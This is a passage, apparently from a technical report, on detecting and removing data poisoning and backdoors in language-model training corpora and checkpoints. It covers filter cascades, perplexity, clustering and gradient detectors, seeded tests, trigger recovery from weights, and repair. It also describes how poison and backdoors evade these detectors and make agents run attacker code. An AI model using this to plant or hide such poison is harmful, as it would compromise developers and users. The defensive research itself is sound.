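3. A cheap language model writes out 20 claims from each document and compares each claim with ten passages from trusted references.
4. A stronger model examines the flagged documents and searches for further evidence.
5. Experts read what is left and decide what to delete.

The table assumes that the first and last of the five stages each detect 95% of the false articles that reach them, and that the middle three each detect 90%. It also assumes that the third stage wrongly flags 2% of clean documents and that the fourth clears 95% of those.

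| Stage | Documents that reach it | Approximate cost | False articles that reach it | False articles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Topic | 1 billion | $8,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 2. Specific claims | 100 million | $700 | 1,900 | 190 |
| 3. Comparison with references | 20 million | $23,500 | 1,710 | 171 |
| 4. Stronger model with search | 401,500 | $20,000 | 1,539 | 154 |
| 5. Experts | 21,400 | $89,000 | 1,385 | 69 |

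The total is about $141,000. The estimates for the first two stages use the speed that Godey and colleagues reported and an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, with the GPU time tripled so that the classifiers can read whole documents. The first stage also includes $750 for labelling a sample. The third stage uses the OpenAI batch prices from the previous section. The fourth assumes 50,000 tokens per document at $1 per million tokens, and the fifth assumes five minutes of human review per document at $50 an hour. People account for nearly two thirds of the cost, although they review only one document in 47,000.

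The cascade deletes few clean documents, because an expert reads each one first. Its weakness is recall. Every stage catches at least 90% of the false articles it receives, but together they catch only

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 66%.

The other 684 articles stay in the corpus. If they were backdoor poison, they would far exceed the 100 that a developer can tolerate. To catch 95% with five stages, each stage would need a recall of about 99%.

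The team can use the experts' findings to catch some of the missed articles. Once an expert has rejected a false claim about a vaccine, for example, the team can search the whole corpus for paraphrases of it and check everything else from the same website owners. This also covers pages that the first two classifiers did not flag. If the search found 80% of the missed articles, about 137 would remain.

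The estimate depends most on the share of clean documents that the third stage wrongly flags, here 2%. If that share were the 56% implied by the NYU figures, more than 11 million documents would go on to the stronger model, at a cost of about $560,000. Experts would then have to read about 560,000 documents, which would take 47,000 hours and cost $2.3 million. A team would do better to improve its references before paying for a larger judge, because every true statement missing from the references can send clean documents to the most expensive stages.

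## Looking for poison by its statistical traces

A cascade like the one above can find only the kinds of false claims its designers thought to check for. Anomaly detection can be used without knowing in advance what the poison says. A program measures some property of every document, such as how predictable its wording is, and flags documents with unusual values. This depends on the assumption that malicious data differs statistically from ordinary data, as Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *DualSentinel*. The assumption often holds for crude poison, but it has failed in several tests with poison that reads like ordinary text. In a corpus of a billion documents, even a very accurate detector would also produce millions of false alarms.

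| Signal | What the program measures | Assumption about the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable text | How hard the words are to predict | It contains strange words or clumsy passages |
| Clusters of near-copies | How close documents are in wording or meaning | The attacker wrote many similar documents |
| Unusual activations | The numbers inside a model while it reads a document | The model processes poison differently from clean text |
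| Unusual gradients | How training on a document would change the model | Poison changes the model differently from clean text |

Activations and gradients can show differences that a human reader wouldn't notice, but computing them requires a trained model.

### Improbable text

A perplexity filter uses a language model to flag documents that are unusually hard to predict. The developer has to choose a cut-off. *BhashaGuard* (2026), a defence for Hindi text, uses the 95th percentile of clean sentences, so it flags about 5% of clean text by design. At that rate, a billion clean documents would produce 50 million false alarms.

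Such a filter can catch gibberish, but attackers can now use a language model to write the poison, and other language models predict such text easily. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), poisoned answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for clean ones. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) compared 100 poisoned and 100 clean examples of step-by-step reasoning. A cut-off that caught 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is worse than deleting examples at random.

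Flagging text that is too predictable doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured passages planted for a search system, not for training, but the difficulty is the same. On one set of questions, clean passages had a mean perplexity of 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1, while planted passages averaged 12.2 with a standard deviation of 2.1, well inside the range of the clean ones. A perplexity filter separated the two groups hardly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 54.8%. Among financial texts, the planted passages were more fluent than the clean ones, and a filter against low perplexity would have penalised the most reliable legitimate passages.

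ONION, a related method, removes single words that make a text much harder to predict, so it should suit backdoors whose trigger is an odd word. But in 11 of the 16 settings tested in *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the attack still worked on more than 80% of triggered prompts after ONION had processed them.

### Clusters of near-copies

An attacker who needs hundreds of documents for one purpose is likely to write similar ones. Routine cleaning already removes documents with nearly the same wording. To find documents that say the same thing in different words, a program can turn each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors, and then look for dense groups.

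The web also has many harmless clusters of similar documents, such as weather reports, recipes and accounts of the same football match. A cluster of 250 documents is therefore weak evidence of poisoning without provenance. It deserves attention if all the documents come from a few domains that changed owner in the same month.

Clustering can also find groups where none exist. Zhao and colleagues tested CUBE, which clusters a model's internal representations of the training examples. CUBE caught at least 98% of the poison in every setting. But when the data contained no poison, it kept only 73% of the examples on average, and only 57% on one dataset.

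### Unusual activations

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In 2018, two research groups proposed using activations to find poisoned training examples. Both worked mainly with image classifiers, where the attacker had added a small mark to some of the training images and given them the wrong label.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this procedure:

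1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. For every image xᵢ with a given label, record the activations of a late layer as a vector R(xᵢ), and subtract the label's average vector, R̄.
3. Find the direction v along which these vectors vary most.
4. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
5. Delete the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as could plausibly be poisoned, and train again.

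The procedure works because the network learns to treat the mark as strong evidence for the label, which moves the poisoned images away from the others. With 5,000 clean images per label and 250 or 500 poisoned ones, the retrained networks misclassified marked images about as rarely as networks trained without poison. In one run, the attack failed even though the procedure missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images.

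Tran and colleagues also prove when the method is sure to work. Let μ_D and μ_W be the average vectors of the clean and poisoned examples, σ² a limit on the variance within each group, and ε the poisoned share. The method separates the groups if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε.

The condition requires the two averages to be about 11σ apart when 5% of the examples are poisoned, and about 4,900σ apart when 250 documents in a billion are. The method may still work when the gap is smaller, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the condition gives no assurance for poison this rare. A web corpus also has no labels to divide it into comparable groups, so the direction of greatest variation would more likely reflect language or topic than poison.

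In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) started with the same kind of data. They took the activations of the last hidden layer, reduced them to a few dimensions and split each label's examples into two clusters. More than 99% of the time, the poison fell into a different cluster from the clean data. One of their three tests used text, a collection of film reviews.

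The algorithm produces two clusters even if all the data is clean, so the defender must decide whether either is poison. A much smaller cluster is suspicious, because clean data tended to split about evenly. A slower check is to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and see whether it labels those examples differently. In a corpus with 250 poisoned documents among a billion, a two-way split would almost certainly follow some larger division, such as the one between prose and lists.

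Attackers soon got past these methods. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) ran the spectral method on the class known to contain the 100 poisoned images and let it flag 135 images. In most tests, it flagged none of the poisoned images, because they hardly differed from the clean ones.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested whether detectors could recognise inputs that set off a backdoor in a fine-tuned language model. All of them exceeded an AUROC of 94% on a simple trigger once the model had learned it well. On harder backdoors, two standard activation-based detectors did little better than guessing, while the paper's new method, which does not depend on activation patterns, was nearly perfect. However, this method examines inputs to a trained model rather than documents in a corpus.

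### Unusual gradients

A gradient shows how training on one example would adjust each of a model's parameters. GradSentry, which Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026, scores every example by its own gradient, so it doesn't have to compare examples with each other. It works in five steps:

1. The model reads one training example, and the program computes the gradient for the model's output layer, which turns internal numbers into probabilities for the next token.
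2. To save time, the program keeps only an eighth of the gradient's rows and an eighth of its columns.
3. It breaks this table of numbers into separate directions of change and measures the strength of the 16 strongest, σ₁ to σ₁₆.
4. It converts the strengths into shares, pⱼ = σⱼ / Σσ, and computes the normalised entropy H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16. H is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong.
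5. It plots the scores of the whole dataset, looks for a low-scoring and a high-scoring hump, and removes everything above the valley between them. If there is no clear valley, it uses a cut-off of 0.7.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a model has to learn two things from a poisoned example, the normal task and the link between trigger and response, so the example's gradient is spread over more directions. They tested this by training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on four question-answering datasets. Each dataset had 3,401 to 5,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. Three of the four attacks inserted words or sentences as triggers, and the fourth used a biblical writing style.

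| Dataset | Poison caught | F1 score | Examples kept when all were clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 69.7–73.4% | 89.4% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 99.8–99.9% | 99.9% |
| CoQA | 100% | 99.6–99.7% | 99.9% |
| NQ | 100% | 97.4–97.7% | 99.4% |

After filtering, none of the 16 attacks worked. Judging by the F1 scores, more than 40% of the flagged WebQA examples were clean, which is tolerable in a dataset of a few thousand. GradSentry also caught all the poison when its share of the data ranged from 1% to 90%.

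These are the best results of any detector described here, but the tests were narrow. Every attack made the model add the same sentence, an invitation to click on a link, and the added length may explain much of the signal. The gradient of the output layer is a sum with one term for each token the model learns to produce. Correct answers in such datasets are usually a few words long, so their gradients can have only a few strong directions. An extra sentence adds terms to the gradient, which can then spread over more directions whether or not the sentence is malicious. A test with equally long clean answers would show how much of the effect comes from length. The gradient of a 1,500-token web document has many terms whether the document is clean or poisoned.

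Zhao and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector by surrounding the poison with ordinary text. The detector still caught all of the poison, though they did not test poison optimised directly for a low score.

Computing power is not the main obstacle. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on short questions. If web documents took no longer, a billion of them would need 5,600 to 13,900 GPU-hours, or about $17,000 to $42,000 at $3 an hour.

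Other methods compare the gradients of training examples with those of behaviour the developer already knows is unwanted. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, processed 939,343 post-training examples in about an hour on eight GPUs. They tested whether the method could tell insecure code from similar secure code, using harmful answers from models trained on the insecure code as a reference. The AUROC was 86.5% for one model and only 60.4% for another. They also removed the 20% of a post-training dataset whose effect on the model most resembled that of unsafe answers. This cut the success of an automated method for obtaining harmful answers by up to 22%, and the models mostly kept their abilities. A developer might accept losing a fifth of a post-training dataset, but the method can't find harm that nobody has described.

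### Two tests that went badly

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (September 2026), Furukawa and Oprea tested filters on a dataset like one a company might collect from its users. It had 5,040 clean examples, mostly mathematics questions with answers, and 100 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were meant to make the trained model reveal other users' questions, but looked like ordinary material on the subject.

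The researchers ran three anomaly detectors on the instructions, the responses and both together, and also tried an LLM judge. They write that most of these ten configurations found no poison, though their table shows five that found none. The best, a detector run only on responses, caught 38.8% of the poison, and 63% of its flags were false. The judge, which checked each example for relevance, safety and privacy, caught about four poisoned examples and flagged more than 200 clean ones.

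The researchers even gave the anomaly detectors an advantage by setting them to flag 2% of the examples, the true share of poison, which a company would not know.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026) gave the defender much more information, but the defences still worked poorly. The poison consisted of short, harmless-looking answers to general instructions, and it made models favour a chosen target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers measured success by asking a trained model 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country and counting how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

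No filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned samples. Filters that looked for unusual word frequencies caught 4.1% to 5.4%. An LLM judge told only to look for something suspicious caught 0.1% to 1.2%. Even when given the target and exactly how the attack worked, the judge caught only 1.4% to 5.8%. On clean data, the basic word filter wrongly flagged 3.6% of samples and the judge without those details flagged 7.8%, so neither did noticeably better than random deletion.

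The poison still worked after filtering. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, named the target in 22% to 66% of its answers after training on the samples the informed judge had kept, compared with 33% to 80% when the researchers instead deleted a random tenth of the samples. Having another model paraphrase every answer helped more, but GPT-4.1 still named the target in 8% to 60% of its answers. A smaller version of GPT-4.1 did so in 30% to 82% of its answers after filtering with four detectors based on text vectors, including spectral signatures and activation clustering. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

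Three features of the experiment limit what it implies for a web corpus. The researchers had already discarded samples in which a similar judge noticed the target, so the judge's low recall partly results from the test's design. The datasets were entirely poisoned unless stated otherwise, and methods that look for outliers need a clean majority for comparison. Finally, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned samples rather than their number. For one target, 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Nobody could plausibly supply 40% of a web crawl, but a supplier of fine-tuning data could poison that much of a dataset.

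### Ten million flags

Rare poison defeats even detectors much better than these. Suppose a detector catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a corpus of a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, it flags

0.99 × 250 ≈ 248 poisoned documents and 0.01 × 999,999,750 ≈ 10 million clean ones.

About one flagged document in 40,000 is poison. Reviewing every flagged document by hand, at five minutes each and $50 an hour, would take more than 830,000 hours and cost about $42 million. For half the flagged documents to be poison, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to one in four million.

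| Collection | Poisoned documents | Real flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning set of 5,140 | 100 | 99 | 50 | 66% |
| A million documents | 250 | 248 | 10,000 | 2.4% |
| A billion documents | 250 | 248 | 10 million | 0.0025% |

Low precision makes it hopeless to investigate the flagged documents, but the filter can still protect the model if the developer deletes all ten million without review. That would leave two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than the roughly 100 at which a simple backdoor begins to work.

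A developer could also accept lower recall to keep more clean text. If a stricter cut-off caught 80% of the 250 poisoned documents and reduced the false-positive rate to 0.1%, 50 poisoned documents would remain and the filter would remove only a million clean ones. These figures hold only if the detector works on the kind of poison the attacker has chosen.

### What the deleted documents contain

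Losing 1% of a corpus is a small loss next to the more than 96% of web documents that the Olmo 3 developers discarded. It is probably harmless if the false alarms are spread evenly or fall on subjects with plenty of other text, such as celebrity news and product listings.

Anomaly detectors flag whatever is unusual, so they wrongly flag some kinds of text more often than others. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains that perplexity filters keep text that resembles the filtering model's training data, and that common cleaning methods in effect filter out minority dialects and languages with little text. Simpler tools can have the same fault. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the banned-word list used for C4, an older web dataset, is known to remove a disproportionate amount of African American Language.

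An overall false-positive rate can hide this. Suppose two million of the billion documents are in one dialect and the detector flags 60% of them. The dialect loses 1.2 million documents, while the rate for the whole corpus can still be 1%.

Minority views and rare expertise face the same risk. In the early 1980s, an article correctly arguing that bacteria cause stomach ulcers would have been an outlier among medical texts.

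Before deleting anything, a developer should measure the detector's false-positive rate separately for each language, dialect and subject, using text that people have checked. Where the rate is high, the detector should only flag documents for closer review.

### Where anomaly detection works

Crude triggers are the easiest to detect. Draganov and colleagues ran their basic filters on an older backdoor dataset whose poisoned samples contained a fixed, made-up word. The word-frequency filter and the judge each caught 100% of these samples, and the word-frequency filter raised no false alarms. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which spectral signatures detected fixed triggers in simple code models at a high rate.

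Quality filters can also catch poison that isn't designed to look natural. Bouaziz and colleagues ran a ready-made quality classifier on their indirect poison, and it rated every sample as low quality. They also suggest a perplexity filter, but the poison's average perplexity of 8.6 would not have stood out among the clean texts in some of the tests above.

Statistical checks also work well on mass-produced copies, especially if the attacker reuses a few templates. These checks take little enough compute to run on the whole corpus, though an attacker can have a language model vary the wording.

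In small curated fine-tuning sets, poison makes up a larger share of the data, which helps the defender. A detector as good as the one in the example would flag about 150 of 5,140 examples, which one person could read in two days. Furukawa and Oprea's results are still discouraging, because such a detector may not exist for every attack.

Detectors also do well on known attack families. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two published attacks that hide messages in innocent-looking answers, and gave a GPT-5 judge a description of the attacks and their code. The judge removed all 1,035 poisoned examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. A developer should keep examples of every published attack and search for each kind, but expect these searches to miss new kinds.

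### Why pretraining is largely untested

Most of these experiments used fine-tuning data or small labelled datasets, partly because detectors are easier to test on them. To score a detector, researchers need to know which examples are poisoned, and *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out that real-world corpora lack these labels. Researchers therefore plant their own poison, usually in a few thousand examples, and train a model in hours. Repeating this for pretraining means building many models from scratch. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) calls identifying poisoned samples in large datasets "both costly and impractical" and proposes one defence that tests only the finished model.

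Research on poisoned pretraining data has mostly studied attacks. Souly and colleagues list filtering before training among the defences that still need work, and Zhao and colleagues say that using GradSentry on pretraining data needs more work too. The smallest share of poison in GradSentry's tests was 1%, which is 40,000 times larger than 250 documents in a billion. No published result shows whether the two humps in the scores would still be visible at that lower share.

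Pretraining documents also differ in form from fine-tuning examples, which have a question and an answer, so a backdoor shows up as an odd answer. A web page has no such structure, and the poison may be one sentence in a long article, so its gradient mixes with that of the surrounding text. The prose documents that worked best for Hu and colleagues may contain no odd answer to detect. The researchers doubt that developers can guarantee clean data and think it is more practical to monitor what a deployed agent does.

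It is also unclear which model should compute the activations or gradients. A model at the start of pretraining assigns low probability to almost all text, so poison would hardly stand out. A finished model may already have learned the poison from an earlier crawl, which is also a weakness of LLM judges.

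## Testing the cleaning and the trained model

A few hundred poisoned documents among a billion are too rare to find by reading samples of a cleaned corpus. Developers learn more by planting harmless test documents before cleaning and counting how many remain afterward. Developers also need to test the trained model, because some poison may get through and ordinary benchmarks seldom reveal it.

### What a random audit can rule out

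Suppose a team reads n randomly chosen documents and finds no poison. If a share p of the corpus is poisoned, the probability of finding nothing is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the poison rate is below about 3/n.

If an audit of 10,000 documents finds none poisoned, a corpus of a billion could still contain 300,000 poisoned documents. Ruling out 250, or 0.000025% of the corpus, would require reading 12 million documents and finding none poisoned. At five minutes per document and $50 an hour, that would take a million hours and cost $50 million.

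The calculation also assumes that the readers recognise every poisoned document they read. If they recognise only a share s of them, the bound rises to 3/(sn). An LLM judge could process 12 million documents for about $900 at the OpenAI batch price used earlier. But a judge that detects only one poisoned document in 20 would have to process 240 million for the same bound, and its false alarms would far outnumber its correct detections.

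Random audits work better on small groups of suspicious documents. If a provenance log lists 20,000 pages from domains that recently changed owner, 250 poisoned documents among them would make up 1.25% of the group. Finding no poison in 240 randomly chosen pages would rule out that level of poisoning with about 95% confidence.

### Planting harmless documents

In a seeded test, defenders put documents of their own through the cleaning process:

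1. They write documents that resemble poison but would do no harm if they got through, such as false claims about an invented drug.
2. They add these seeds to their own copy of the raw crawl, before text extraction, and keep a separate list of the record numbers. A visible mark in the text could affect the filters.
3. For each seed, they add a control, a clean document of similar length and style on the same kind of page.
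4. They run the whole process, count the surviving seeds and controls, and delete them all before training.

Graf and colleagues ran this type of test by planting comments in saved web pages and using the original comments as controls. A developer who uses a model to rewrite pages must also check whether the meaning of each seed survived, because a rewritten claim no longer matches the original wording.

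The controls are necessary because routine cleaning discards most web pages, whether or not they contain poison. The results below are invented and assume 1,000 seeds and 1,000 controls of each style.

| Style of seed | Seeds that survive | Controls that survive | Recall | Survivors if an attacker plants 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense after a made-up word | 1 | 60 | 99.9% | 2 or 3 |
| Reworded copies of one article | 20 | 60 | 98% | 50 |
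| Comment below an article | 40 | 45 | 96% | 100 |
| False claim in encyclopedic prose | 150 | 155 | 85% | 375 |

Overall, 211 of the 4,000 seeds survive, for a recall of 94.7%. This is just short of the 96% needed to leave no more than 100 of 2,500 poisoned documents. An attacker who writes encyclopedic prose would get 375 documents through, which is enough for a simple backdoor.

Seeded comments and encyclopedic prose survive almost as often as their clean controls, so the filters barely detect the poison in them. Nearly all the recall comes from routine cleaning, which an attacker can offset by planting more documents. At a survival rate of 15%, planting about 1,700 documents is enough to get 250 into the corpus.

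The number of seeds limits how precisely recall can be measured. If 40 of 1,000 seeded comments survive, the true recall could be anywhere from about 94.6% to 97.1%. If none survive, the 3/n rule applies again, this time to the share the filters miss. Demonstrating a recall of 96% takes at least 75 seeds of one style, and demonstrating 99.75% takes 1,200. These numbers are manageable because the defenders choose how many seeds to plant.

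Testing a filter on the attacks its designers used to build it also overstates how well it works. In the experiments by Draganov and colleagues, a judge given information about two published attacks removed all the poison from those attacks, while no filter caught more than 6% of a new kind of poison. One team should therefore write the seeds and hold back some styles until the final test, while another team tunes the filters. Once the filters have been adjusted to a style, testing them on it no longer shows how they would handle something new.

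### Why ordinary benchmarks miss backdoors

A benchmark question can set off a backdoor only if it contains the trigger. Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so there are about 69 billion possible two-token triggers and 18 quadrillion three-token triggers. A tester can't try them all. Post-training on clean data may also leave the backdoor in place.

Benchmarks can also miss harm because they measure the wrong thing. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a model write long summaries when the user asks for short ones. The attack poisoned 2% of the training examples that asked for brevity. With the trigger present, summaries of legal cases were six to seven times as long as usual. They were still accurate and relevant, so a quality test would miss the problem, but customers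 who pay by the token would pay much more. Standard exams also missed the harm in the NYU experiment's medical models, which had no trigger.

A backdoor may leave small traces in benchmark scores. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared backdoored models with clean ones trained in the same way. Average accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' accuracy, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, moved by up to 10%. They fell after attacks that stopped models from refusing harmful requests and rose after attacks that made models negative. The researchers recommend watching for such changes, but someone who downloads a model usually has no matching clean copy to compare it with.

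### What an auditor can recover from the weights

ToxScreen is a collection of about 800 backdoored models, built from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each backdoored model on at most a few thousand examples, 1% to 10% of which were poisoned. The attacks made models answer harmful requests, label dangerous prompts as safe, write in a negative tone or disparage a particular person. The triggers included a single word, a phrase, a group of related names and a writing style.

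The auditor in these tests has the model's weights (its parameters) and knows what kind of behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean model for comparison. The auditor also doesn't know whether the model contains a backdoor.

The most successful method was also the simplest. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each one into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

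This result depends on help that a real auditor would not have. The researchers added the trigger to the list of candidates and inserted every candidate at the trigger's position in training. They therefore showed that an auditor can often recognise a trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding one. An auditor could try every token in a vocabulary, but not every phrase.

Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one. They kept finding jailbreaks, which are texts that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, even if it has no backdoor.

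Jailbreaks also caused false alarms in the token ranking. In one 8-billion-parameter model, half of the ordinary tokens led to harmful answers at least 53% of the time. In a smaller model trained to label prompts, 97% of random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe", so ranking first did little to distinguish the trigger from other tokens. In another case, the trigger ranked only 345th. The study gives no false-alarm rate for deciding whether a model is backdoored.

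To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers examined how the model's parameters produce the behaviour. Let B measure how strongly the model's refusal mechanism responds to an input x, and let θ stand for the parameters. They computed

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

which describes how changing the input changes the parameters' influence on refusal. Let σ₁ be the largest singular value of M, a measure of its strength. For each candidate c, they calculated the ratio

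ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it.

A trigger that bypasses the refusal mechanism should make this ratio small. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The same study uses a threshold of 0.70 elsewhere, so the method needs a test on new models with a threshold fixed in advance.

Triggers based on meaning were easier to find approximately than exactly. A backdoor trained on several ways of referring to Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" in up to 97% of prompts. An auditor could discover that prominent American politicians activate the backdoor without learning which one the attacker had chosen. But when the trigger is the subject of a conversation, searching through tokens won't reveal it unless the auditor already suspects that subject.

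### Other detectors from 2026

In February, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner that creates its own list of candidates. It prompts the model with special tokens that normally mark the parts of a chat, which can make the model reproduce fragments of its poisoned training data. The scanner then looks for suspicious strings in these fragments and scores them by three signs:

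- The model pays attention to the string almost independently of the rest of the prompt.
- The string makes the model's output much more predictable.
- Partial or misspelled versions of the string also work.

According to TechForge (2026), a trade publisher, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true rate could still be about 20%. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors whose trigger produces a fixed response, can miss other types, and shouldn't be a developer's only defence.

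Attempts to recover training data can also fail. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responded to obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. Microsoft's use of chat markers might draw out more, but poison from pretraining may be even harder to recover because it is a tiny part of what the model learned. Souly and colleagues also found that inputs that nearly match a trigger stop activating the backdoor as clean training continues, which weakens the scanner's third sign.

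Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, assumes that the auditor has both the original and fine-tuned models. A script calculates which tokens the change in weights affects most and writes a one-page summary. A language model then compares the summary with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The main backdoor made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong address.

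An auditor who can only exchange text with a model might use self-feeding, a method described in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026). The auditor gives each of the model's answers back to it as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. The text tends to drift toward the fine-tuning data and may eventually include a trigger.

| Method | What the auditor has | What it found | False alarms |
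|---|---|---|---|
| Token ranking, Hughes and colleagues | Weights and a list that includes the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | No overall rate |
| Weight summary, Bulut | Original and fine-tuned weights, plus clean fine-tuned models | 40 of 47 backdoored models | 7 of 320 clean models |
| Self-feeding, Hasan and Hossain | Text access only | Backdoors in 5 of 6 models | 2 of 25 flags |

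The weight summary did worse on backdoors it was not designed for. It found 11 of 16 that used a look-alike address, 6 of 15 that added an extra request, and none of 12 that changed one character. It also missed all 48 backdoored adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to an otherwise unchanged model. Running both models on six example tasks and comparing their likely next tokens worked better, finding 46 of the 47 main backdoors and 41 of the 48 adapters. An auditor who has the original model should start with this simpler comparison.

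Self-feeding worked from only 19.2% of starting prompts, so an auditor has to try many. The test backdoors also produced openly malicious text, which is easier to recognise than a slightly wrong dose.

A detector's false-alarm rate may not hold for models trained differently. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that raised no false alarms on clean models trained with the usual settings but flagged both clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the size of each weight change fixed the problem. An auditor should test a detector on clean models from several training recipes before trusting its published rate.

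Attackers can adapt too. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to keep their internal activity on clean inputs close to that of the original model. Excluding one model that the training had ruined, attacks that changed the tone of answers still worked on an average of 68% of triggered prompts. Attacks on refusal mostly failed under the same constraint.

### Datasets and models from other people

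Cleaning a web corpus doesn't remove poison that arrives later, in a downloaded post-training dataset or a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft analysis from November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn that poison in either can make a coding agent run an attacker's commands. Checkpoints are an attractive target because training is expensive and developers share the results. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, points out that compromising one popular model can affect many users.

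A post-training dataset is small enough for a random audit to be useful. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor by fine-tuning, even in a dataset of 100,000. If readers can recognise the poison, checking 6,000 random examples from a dataset of that size and finding none would rule out 50 or more poisoned examples with about 95% confidence. At two minutes per example, the audit would take 200 hours. The developer should also record where the dataset came from and verify its hash, as with web documents.

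An attacker with access to a checkpoint can plant a backdoor without using training data. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate experiment in which researchers did this by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. In one example, a change of date made the agent download and run the attacker's code. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

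Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that leading AI agents can identify such edits. Pogorelec adds that reliable detection requires the original weights. Legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while these edits make large changes to a few groups of weights. The company recommends comparing every checkpoint with its stated base model before deployment and after each update.

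Such comparisons can't find poison from pretraining, because the original model already contains it.

### Tracing and removing the source

When a test finds a backdoor or a planted belief, the developer should first limit the damage. Pogorelec lists measures that help even when cleaning has failed: giving an agent few permissions, running its code in isolation, restricting its network access and requiring human approval for risky actions.

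Next, the developer can search the corpus for the trigger, the unwanted response and paraphrases of either, then use the provenance log to trace each match to a website, a collection date and other documents from the same owner. This search won't find indirect poison like that of Bouaziz and colleagues, so the developer may have to remove everything from a suspected source.

The search should include data made from the poisoned pages, such as rewritten versions and question sets. The developer should also keep a secure copy of what it removes, because real poison is valuable for testing the next version of the filters.

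### Further training and targeted repair

The cheapest way to repair a model trained on poisoned data is to train it further on clean data. Kim and Lee (2026) tested this in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, using models fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, 20% of which were poisoned to make the models insult the user when a trigger appeared. The table shows how often the attack worked on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

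| Trigger | No repair | Clean fine-tuning | Mixing in clean weights | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 48.6% | 30.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Sentence structure | 87.6% | 79.8% | 59.6% | 0% |
| Fixed sentence | 82.1% | 69.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Writing style of a particular model | 60.6% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% |

Clean fine-tuning used only 128 examples, so it was a weak version of the repair. Souly and colleagues got better results with 2,000 examples, but those examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* cites earlier work in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training.

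Mixing in clean weights means replacing half the model's parameters with those of a clean model and then fine-tuning. It worked well against three of the four triggers, but it requires a clean version of the same model.

The two-stage method deliberately adds more backdoors. Kim and Lee put four triggers of their own into 4% of the fine-tuning data and paired each with a string of random words. The idea is that the model will represent all the backdoors, including the attacker's, in a similar way. In the second stage, they trained it to ignore the triggers they knew, using the 128 clean examples and minimising

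L = CE(x, y) − λ log σ( π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d) ).

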